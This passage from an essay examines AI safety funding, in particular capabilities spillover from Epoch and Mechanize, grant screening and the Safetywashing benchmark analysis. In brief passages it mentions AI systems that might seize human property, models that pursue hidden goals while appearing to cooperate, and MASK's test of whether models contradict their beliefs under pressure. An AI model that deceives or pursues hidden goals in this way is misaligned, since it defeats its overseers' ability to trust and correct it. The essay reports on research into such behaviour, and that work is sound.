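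Erdil has also argued that AI systems should be easier to control than employees, because a developer can adjust an AI system's preferences through training, while a manager can only choose between workers who already have their own goals. He thought this might remove the problem that an employee's interests differ from the firm's. Critics object that nobody yet knows how to set those preferences reliably. One of them added that people trade partly because their labour is worth something. If human labour became worthless while people still owned land and capital, AI systems that didn't care about people would gain more by taking their property than by trading for it. On that view, automating the economy makes alignment more urgent.

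Sevilla's reasons were partly personal. He wrote that getting AI-driven growth in 10 years rather than 20 could make a big difference to his older relatives. He also said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if the delay cut the chance that AI turns out badly from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. Some forum readers thought this showed too little concern for strangers. Others answered that he was giving more weight to people alive today than to future generations, as Bostrom does in his argument for moving quickly.

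He could refuse that trade for the sake of his family and still accept a six-month delay. Spread evenly over 100 years, a reduction of 14 percentage points is about 0.012 points per month. By the forum commenter's guess used in earlier sections, a month's delay when two years remain gives a reduction of up to 0.06 points, five times as much.

Mechanize's founders later argued, in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), that full automation is inevitable and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. This is hard to reconcile with their claims about the benefits, since a company that barely changes when automation arrives can take little credit for the extra growth.

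### From simulated offices to Google

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments. A coding agent enters a simulated software company and gets a task, such as adding a feature, deploying an application or finding a bug in unfamiliar code. The agent chooses its own approach, and a program scores the result. A developer can use the scores to test the model or to train it, by adjusting its parameters so that actions that led to high scores become more likely.

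METR's tests work in much the same way, except that the scores go into a report instead of back into the model. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes GBA Eval, a public test that Mechanize released in May 2026. It gives an agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Forecasters could learn a good deal from the results.

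Mechanize's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* stated, "We sell to the leading AI labs." Dataconomy's *ai labs invest in rl environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Mechanize was working with Anthropic. If that is right, people who object to Mechanize on safety grounds should also object to Anthropic, whose founders say they take the risk seriously.

Mechanize has not failed, though it hasn't automated the economy. In 2025, some forum readers had thought the fuss about it was out of proportion because start-ups with enormous ambitions nearly always fail. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. That August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, who numbered only about 35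 according to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. The proposed price was about 170 times the two Open Philanthropy grants to Epoch combined.

The deal was complete by September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly went there too. They work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and its final adjustments. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. Google had sought a non-exclusive licence, which would leave Mechanize free to sell the same technology to Google's rivals.

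Google's offer shows that the company expected a large commercial benefit, but the offer is weak evidence about how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive. Google wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, and a company can catch up without advancing the frontier. Catching up carries its own risk, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race, competitors take less care when they are close together. Other start-ups also sell training environments, and the largest AI companies build their own, so most of what Mechanize supplied would have come from somewhere else.

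Suppose Mechanize nevertheless brought superintelligence forward by two weeks when it was two years away. By the forum commenter's guess, this would add at most 0.03 percentage points of risk. Epoch's donors would be responsible for only part of that, because the founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch.

Barnett had said that the founders were betting on broad automation of ordinary jobs, not on "geniuses in a data center". Critics doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up AI research, and Mechanize's choice of software as its first product supports that doubt. An agent that can find faults in unfamiliar code and work on a large project for a day is as useful to a lab building the next model as it is to an insurance company, and the labs are Mechanize's customers.

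### Staff who take knowledge elsewhere

After Mechanize launched, a critic on LessWrong argued that the greatest damage was to trust. Forecasters need to hire people with varied opinions to avoid bias, and they need safety researchers to talk to them freely. Both become harder if a forecaster may later use what they learned to start a company that speeds up AI. The critic wanted organisations to be more careful about whom they hire, and funders to take this risk into account.

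An Epoch employee replied that this would lead to an "intellectual bubble". The employee argued that people will naturally use what they know for whatever they think best, and that forecasts only from "card-carrying AI safety advocates" would serve the safety community badly. This is worth taking seriously because if Epoch hired only people who expected a catastrophe, a company or government that doubted the danger could dismiss its figures as propaganda. The critic agreed that people should listen to the most accurate forecasters whatever their views, but thought that whether to fund them was a separate question.

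Screening staff would also have been difficult in this case, because Besiroglu was associate director when Epoch began, so a stricter employer would have had no early chance to turn him away. Another reader thought Epoch's mistake was its choice of projects, and said it should have avoided work such as testing how well AI can operate a computer. A funder can check a list of projects much more easily than it can predict what someone will believe in three years.

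The alternative is a rule about what people may do after they leave. Lawyers and doctors must keep confidential what clients and patients tell them, and many governments make officials wait before working for companies they used to deal with. One forum reader imagined a lawyer who spends years being trained by an environmental charity and then moves straight to a timber company for a large pay rise. Most people would think badly of that lawyer, even if the lawyer shared no confidential documents. The reader still doubted that the comparison was close enough to show that Barnett had done wrong.

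A rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer would dislike would also apply to people who leave OpenAI over safety concerns and then warn the public about what they saw. A narrower rule that protected only information shared in confidence would be easier to defend, but it would have done little to stop Mechanize, because nobody has shown that the founders used such information.

A waiting period would have had more effect. If Besiroglu and Erdil had agreed not to work on AI capabilities for a year after leaving Epoch, they couldn't have joined Mechanize until around May 2026, about three months before Google's offer became public. But some good researchers would refuse a job on those terms, and Epoch competes for staff with companies that pay far more.

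After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch committed to telling contributors about industry funding before they take part, and to disclosing publicly which companies pay for its work and what data they can access. It did disclose this in July 2025, when it released the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of 50 problems, and stated that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to some of the problems. Two of the five people who developed the method behind the Capabilities Index worked at Google DeepMind, and they are listed as authors on the paper. Readers can therefore allow for a company's influence on a benchmark or an index. But the commitments predate Mechanize by three months, and they don't cover where Epoch's researchers work after they leave.

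## How funders screen out work that would advance capabilities

Epoch's donors couldn't control what its researchers did after they left, but funders do decide which research to pay for. They can exclude some topics, ask applicants how their work might do harm, weigh the safety benefit against the speed-up in capabilities, limit the size of training runs, or require a review before publication. The largest AI safety funder included very few of these measures in its 2025 calls for technical research. Smaller funders mention the problem more often, but mostly leave it to the grantmaker's judgement.

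### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for technical safety research, in grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million. Its guide for applicants (Open Philanthropy, 2025) describes 21 research areas and what the funder wanted from proposals in each. The guide has no rule about capabilities externalities and doesn't tell applicants to explain how their work might speed up AI. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance work lists "project risks" among its criteria. Staff may still have raised the matter privately, since they planned to discuss their biggest concerns with applicants for larger grants.

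Some of the criteria would screen out capabilities work without mentioning it. For research on how models break their developers' rules, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded cases where the model misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expected developers to fix those anyway as they made models more capable. For research on getting models to do more of their reasoning in plain language, it wanted proposals to go further than companies already had reason to go. It applied this counterfactual test to only one of the 21 areas.

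Other criteria favor work that could advance capabilities. For new approaches to aligning superintelligence, Open Philanthropy preferred methods with some chance of using compute as efficiently as today's training. This makes sense because companies are unlikely to adopt a safe method that costs ten times as much, but a more efficient one would speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy also wanted interpretability tools that help testers bring out everything a model can do, for example by removing "noise" from its parameters. It described strong versions of this as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation".

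The guide invited the kind of theory Timaeus worked on. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what makes a computation easy or hard for a network to learn, and suggested studying how real deep learning differs from the idealised case in singular learning theory. It hoped to learn how likely models are to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A developer could use the same knowledge to design better networks, which was Daniel Murfet's main worry.

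Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals in three areas because progress in them had been poor and it might not recognise a good proposal, not because it thought the areas were dangerous. One was the design of more transparent networks. Applicants in that area had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, and Open Philanthropy set no maximum size.

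In its 2025 call for better tests of AI, Open Philanthropy came even closer to capabilities research. It asked how abilities change with model size, compute and the improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better prompts and software. It also asked how much performance each further investment in these improvements would add. Testers need this information to decide when to retest a model, and a company could use it to decide where to spend money. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks with continuous scores and chances for feedback, which are also useful in training environments like those Mechanize sells.

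The call offered money for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", but it did not make this a condition of its grants. Open Philanthropy had already thought about the trade-off, since Ajeya Cotra had surveyed safety researchers about it in 2023. It could easily have added a sentence asking applicants how developers might use their results.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme. The foundation ruled out research that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This rule stops applicants from presenting capabilities research as safety research, but it wouldn't exclude safety research that developers later find useful, such as the induction-heads paper.

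Coefficient Giving still has the 2025 technical call on its website, although applications have closed.

### Funders that rely on personal judgement

On Manifund, donors can divide their money among "regrantors", who choose the grants and publish their reasons. Staff then screen the grants. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who co-directs the research training programme MATS, lists neglected safety work with "a good safety/capabilities trade-off" among his priorities. He means research that may not make money soon but raises the general standard of safety. He weighs the safety benefit against the capabilities gain but gives no numbers or minimum ratio.

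Kidd has raised this concern mainly about the people his grants might help. He gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations, and warned that it might help projects that mostly advance capabilities. He advised it to consider founders' values and each project's trade-off between safety and capabilities, and to find an adviser with experience of judging dual-use research. When he paid for a weekend course in AI safety engineering in Australia, he noted that graduates might go on to capabilities work and said the organiser should select for values as well as skill. He didn't make either grant conditional on following this advice.

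The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, has sometimes funded work on the dual-use problem. In 2022 it gave $9,000 for a workshop to criticise a new alignment research programme and judge how hazardous it was. In 2023 it gave Nicholas Kees Dupuis $120,000 to make language models useful for alignment research "without advancing capabilities". It also paid $8,000 for a series of posts explaining singular learning theory to computer scientists.

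But the fund's managers rarely quantify trade-offs. One guessed that they made explicit estimates of any kind for 5 to 20% of grants. The fund approved $195,000 for Leap Laboratories to develop interpretability methods that work on any type of model. It didn't mention capabilities in its published reasons for the grant. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought in 2023 that general interpretability research was probably worth doing, but he was very unsure whether it did more good than harm.

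A grant can also slow capabilities research by changing what work someone does. The fund often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry, partly because it expected smaller grants to lead some of them to take better-paid jobs. It also gave $8,200 to help one person move from capabilities to safety research. If a grant keeps a good engineer out of an AI company, *t* in the earlier formula could be negative even when the engineer's research has some dual use.

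The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, asks several recommenders to estimate the value of funding each applicant. Its system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like. This gives unusual ideas a better chance of funding but creates a risk of the unilateralist's curse, since one recommender who overestimates a project can get it recommended despite the others' doubts. Tallinn can still decline to pay.

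The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with £15 million, invites proposals on a published list of research problems. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so companies that gain from better models help pay for the research. Funders can easily screen proposals by topic, but two proposals on the same topic can have very different effects on capabilities.

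The Center for AI Safety lets researchers use its computing cluster for free. The cluster's size limits how large their training runs can be, even without a rule against large runs. If the cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips working at 40% of their top speed, a researcher who used all of it for a month would have about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Refusals usually leave no public record, so grants that somebody has defended are much easier to find than those a funder has refused. When a reader asked the maker of one interpretability tool about capabilities, the maker replied that any gain would mostly concern one model and its data, and would do little for other models. Open Philanthropy told applicants for its testing grants that most would get no feedback on their first application, so outsiders can't tell whether it has turned down many projects because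 of capabilities or none. Habryka's objection to a $5 million training run, in his answer to Cotra's survey, is one of the few on record that are specific enough to stop a grant.

### Turning the test into questions and numbers

Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to make these judgements more consistent with a worksheet for researchers. The authors of a paper have to explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it could hasten capabilities or a catastrophe. They also tick a box for each of these that is true:

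- The work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- It helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or doing research.
- It studies an ability that general intelligence strongly predicts.
- It makes AI safer along with, or as a result of, advancing capabilities or the study of AI.

Nearly all research on training dynamics would tick the last box, so a funder who rejected every project with a tick would reject almost the whole field. The written answers are more useful because a funder can later compare them with what developers did. One advocate of measuring safety and capabilities separately complained that without such measurements, researchers get away with asking everyone to trust their calculations.

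In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, published *Safetywashing*, which checks whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

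Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. Suppose a safety benchmark ranks five models in the same order as capability, except that it swaps the second and third. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 0.9, so the benchmark adds little to the capabilities score. If the benchmark instead ranks the models, from most to least capable, third, first, fifth, second and fourth, Σ*d*² is 14 and *ρ* is 0.3.

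Many popular benchmarks turned out to have high correlations. These are approximate values, with signs chosen so that a positive number means more capable models look safer:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.8 |
| ETHICS | Judging whether actions are right or wrong | 0.8 |
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration together | over 0.9 |
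| Calibration error | Calibration alone | 0.2 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge that helps people make weapons | −0.9 |

Two measures of calibration, calibration error and the Brier score, can give different results for the same models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A company that reported the Brier score could therefore present a more accurate model as a safer one, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

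However, the correlation doesn't show what a particular method does. A team might raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making it more honest, without changing its other scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika's older advice to measure safety and capability before and after one change is better for judging a method. A low correlation also isn't enough to recommend a benchmark, since random scores would have a correlation near zero too. Safety properties that improve with capability can still be worth working on if people will rely on models before the improvement comes.

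A more serious problem for funders is that both tests measure models, while dual use often comes from what people learn from the research. The induction-heads paper wasn't meant to improve any model's score, yet the designers of H3 used it. Grantmakers also have to decide before there are any results. They could ask applicants to report both kinds of score at the end, which would help them decide on the next grant.

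The approach has influenced how people design benchmarks. In 2025 Ren, Mazeika and others released MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise says it believes. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so MASK separates honesty from accuracy, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had wanted. The Center for AI Safety also ran a $250,000 competition for new safety benchmarks and gave one of the top prizes to Cybench, which tests how well models can hack. More capable models will generally do better on Cybench, so the centre evidently accepts tests that track capability when the ability they measure is dangerous.

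### The tests applied to two grants

Two grants for related research, three years apart, show what each kind of test can catch:

| Test | Developmental interpretability, 2023 | Resolution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded topics | Would pass, since it aimed to understand training | Would pass, since it aims at alignment |
| Question about harm | The team named the risk but withheld the details | Not covered in its announcement of the grant |
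| Ratio judged by the grantmaker | Not among Kidd's published reasons | Not covered in its announcement of the grant |
| Size of training runs | Mostly small models | "No large training runs", with no figure |
| Review before publication | Decided project by project | Promised, with no published procedure |

The Manifund proposal included the question "How could this project be actively harmful?", and the team refused to give details. That refusal is the best evidence that such a question has an effect, because it gave donors a warning they might not otherwise have seen. The team also wrote that the research agenda "and its impact would not exist without us", so it couldn't argue that someone else would have caused any speed-up anyway.

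Kidd gave $20,000, half of what he was told one paper would cost. He listed several reservations, including Jesse Hoogland's youth, Murfet's inexperience in AI safety, and his own incomplete understanding of the research. He didn't list the risk of advancing capabilities, although the proposal had included it. A grantmaker who doesn't fully understand a theory can hardly estimate how much it would help safety relative to capabilities. The grant was still reasonable, because $20,000 for early work on small models could do little damage. It would have been better if he had asked to see the promised risk assessment before anyone gave more.

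Hoogland is now a co-founder of Resolution, whose $160 million in funding is about 1,100 times what Manifund's donors gave his first project. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution says it won't use its compute for large training runs, but doesn't say that the funder required this.

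The limit should be stated in FLOP, because what counts as "large" changes quickly. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. Then $1 million, about the most that Habryka wanted to see spent on one fine-tuning run, would buy 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The conditional $52 million would buy almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Nothing suggests that Resolution plans such a run, but a figure in FLOP would let outsiders check whether it stays within the limit.

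Even a precise limit on the size of training runs would miss most of the danger here, because teaching AI systems research taste and building research tools don't require large runs. Resolution would have to tick the worksheet's box for work that helps AI do research. A review before publication could catch more of the danger than the limit would.

Coefficient Giving is in a strong position to ask for this because it is Resolution's only funder for now. Donors usually have less control, because an organisation with other funding can accept a grant for its most attractive project and spend the money this frees up on something else. Partly for this reason, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund treated a grant for a Conjecture workshop as only a quarter as cost-effective as it might have been. Coefficient Giving could have made some of the $52 million depend on Resolution publishing its review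 procedure. The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other people's research, so it will soon have to decide how to screen its own applicants.

### Safety donors' money in AI companies

The same donors have also funded AI companies directly, which makes their caution about research grants look inconsistent. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI a three-year, $30 million grant. OpenAI later said its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from others, so the grant was probably about a fifth of its donations. Those three years included most of the work on the scaling laws.

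Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit of its grant to OpenAI to be influence. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days. The grant did not buy enough influence for the board to control the company when it tried. The usual tests for research grants would not have prevented this, because the harm came from making a whole organisation stronger.

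In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. Tallinn's defence is that ordinary venture capitalists would have supplied the money. This defence is stronger for the Anthropic investment than for the OpenAI grant, because investors expected a profit from Anthropic, which a donation to a nonprofit could not offer.

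In 2025 Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit. He no longer profits personally from the shares, but how much the nonprofit can give still depends on their price. Resolution expects "an enormous influx of philanthropic capital" from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's IPO. If so, more of the funders who decide which research is too useful to AI companies will have budgets that grow when those companies do well, and a long pause in AI development could leave them with less to give.
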